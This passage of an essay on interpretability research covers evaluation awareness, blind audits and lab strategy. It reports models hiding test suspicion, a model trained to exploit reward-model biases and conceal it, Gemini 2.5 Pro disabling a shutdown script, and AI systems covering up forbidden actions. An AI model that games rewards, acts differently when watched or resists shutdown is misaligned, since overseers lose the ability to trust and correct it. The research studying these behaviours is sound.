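Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from one pair of prompts. As Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes it, one prompt said roughly that the model was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. In symbols,

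v = activation(test prompt) − activation(real-user prompt),

and the researchers subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Some of that increase could be a side effect of disturbing the activations, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues consider the main difficulty with this kind of experiment. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector.

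The vector required researchers to name the concept first. Sonnet 4.5's system card, the report Anthropic published with the model, also describes a comparison that didn't require this. Researchers looked for dictionary features that had become more active on test scenarios during the last stages of training, and found some for fake or suspicious content. A dictionary could therefore have pointed them towards the problem, although by then the model was often saying that it suspected a test.

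Researchers examined whether Opus 4.6 had suspicions that it did not mention. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to have it replaced and is also having an affair. In one run, it chose not to blackmail him and its reasoning didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a response as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to an evaluation in any of the 50 descriptions. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by accident, this rule would flag about 5% of all responses, so the researchers ran the same procedure on real use for comparison. It flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing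 evaluations.

On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of responses, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed that awareness in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% on one of the 10, which tests whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on another, SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% in conversations from ordinary users who had agreed to share their data.

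Nobody can check directly whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion. Steering towards test awareness increased the measured rate on all six tests they tried, and steering away from it lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite test questions to sound more natural. For example, it turned a formal chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a laboratory. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

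This is good evidence that the descriptions track suspicion, though they miss some of it. On the blackmail test, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own words did. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention it. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests but not for estimating how often Claude believes it is being tested.

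The tool did not start from a list of concepts, but the researchers graded its output for one concept, which already concerned them because of Sonnet 4.5. To find out what else Opus 4.6 represented but did not state, they would have had to read or sort the descriptions without a particular concept to look for.

### Blind audits

The closest existing test of open-ended discovery is the blind audit, in which a team searches a model for a flaw that others have hidden in it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an audit with four teams. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The result doesn't show how much interpretability tools contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training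 data.

The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was first trained on data that included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, including one toward recipes that contain chocolate and one against advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

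Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents. To win, an agent has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting flaws in reward models, so listing the model's odd habits is not enough. In early experiments, agents with a sparse autoencoder could succeed only if the autoencoder's training text included the documents about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an autoencoder may be little more than a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating documents.

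In the 2026 version of the game, both the dictionary and the natural language autoencoder were trained only on general text. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original game. Without access to the model's training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder found the root cause in 12% to 15% of attempts. Anthropic reports that agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

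In a typical successful attempt, the agent asks for a recipe, notices the chocolate, and reads the descriptions of the model's activations. One description, from the point where the reply begins, includes the phrase "known reward model biases". The dictionary had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, presumably because that concept never appeared in its training text, and giving agents the dictionary did not reliably help. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the knowledge. It may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation, but this matters little to an auditor who only wants to discover the secret.

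The agents also had help from earlier research, which they would lack with a new model. That research had found features for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their tools at that layer. When they instead trained natural language autoencoders two thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would not know which layer to choose.

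Repeated attempts only partly make up for a 13% success rate. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time, compared with at most 26% at the baseline rate of under 3%. But the auditor would have to work out which of the ten reports to believe, when most of them would be wrong. Repeated attempts with the same tools are also likely to fail in similar ways.

The natural language autoencoder mainly helped the agents connect odd habits they had already noticed to a common cause. It did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. When agents could search the early training documents, they often looked up "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. The autoencoder added nothing in that case. Agents with all the training data did worse than those with only the early documents, because they expected the problem to lie in the later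 stages of training and mostly searched there. The autoencoder improved their results.

Comparing the model before and after the suspicious training, the way OpenAI compared features and Shone and Dunlap compared neurons, might help more, but it would not reveal a flaw already in the earlier version.

### What the laboratories now expect

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it no longer aims to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they were disappointed by progress on that work, both their own and others', and see no sign that the dictionaries' reconstruction error will go away. Most existing techniques also struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, in which large models reason at length and take many actions in complicated environments. The team now chooses tasks with a measurable outcome, such as extracting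 a hidden goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders contributed a lot to this. It worked on them for much of 2024, and for the first half of the year it measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations. Nanda says he learned little in that time about whether they were useful. When the team turned to practical tasks, it got the negative results mentioned earlier, but it also found that dictionaries were good for generating unexpected hypotheses. One finding from them, directly relevant to cataloguing what a model knows, was that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. The team reduced its work on dictionaries because it thought they did not justify the effort the field was putting into them, not because it considered them useless.

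An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the new approach. The model was supposed to shut down partway through a series of mathematics problems, but it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Without needing to look inside the network, the researchers saw from the model's written reasoning that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

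A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and nobody could have predicted their uses. The team partly agrees. Its members differ on how much basic research the field needs, and they don't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could work with more time. They expect enough researchers to pursue it anyway because they enjoy it.

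Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey explains that the team used to work mainly towards fully understanding how networks function, and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

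The other reasons are about the models. Investigations like DeepMind's depend on informative written reasoning, which Anthropic has found to be less reliable. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic wants to be able to explain such incidents, which often means finding out what the model was representing when it acted. This is narrower than compiling a catalogue, since an investigator starts with a particular action and can ignore most of what the model knows.

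Goodfire remains more optimistic about understanding whole networks, and Tigges and colleagues argue that neurons let researchers study a model on its own terms. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.
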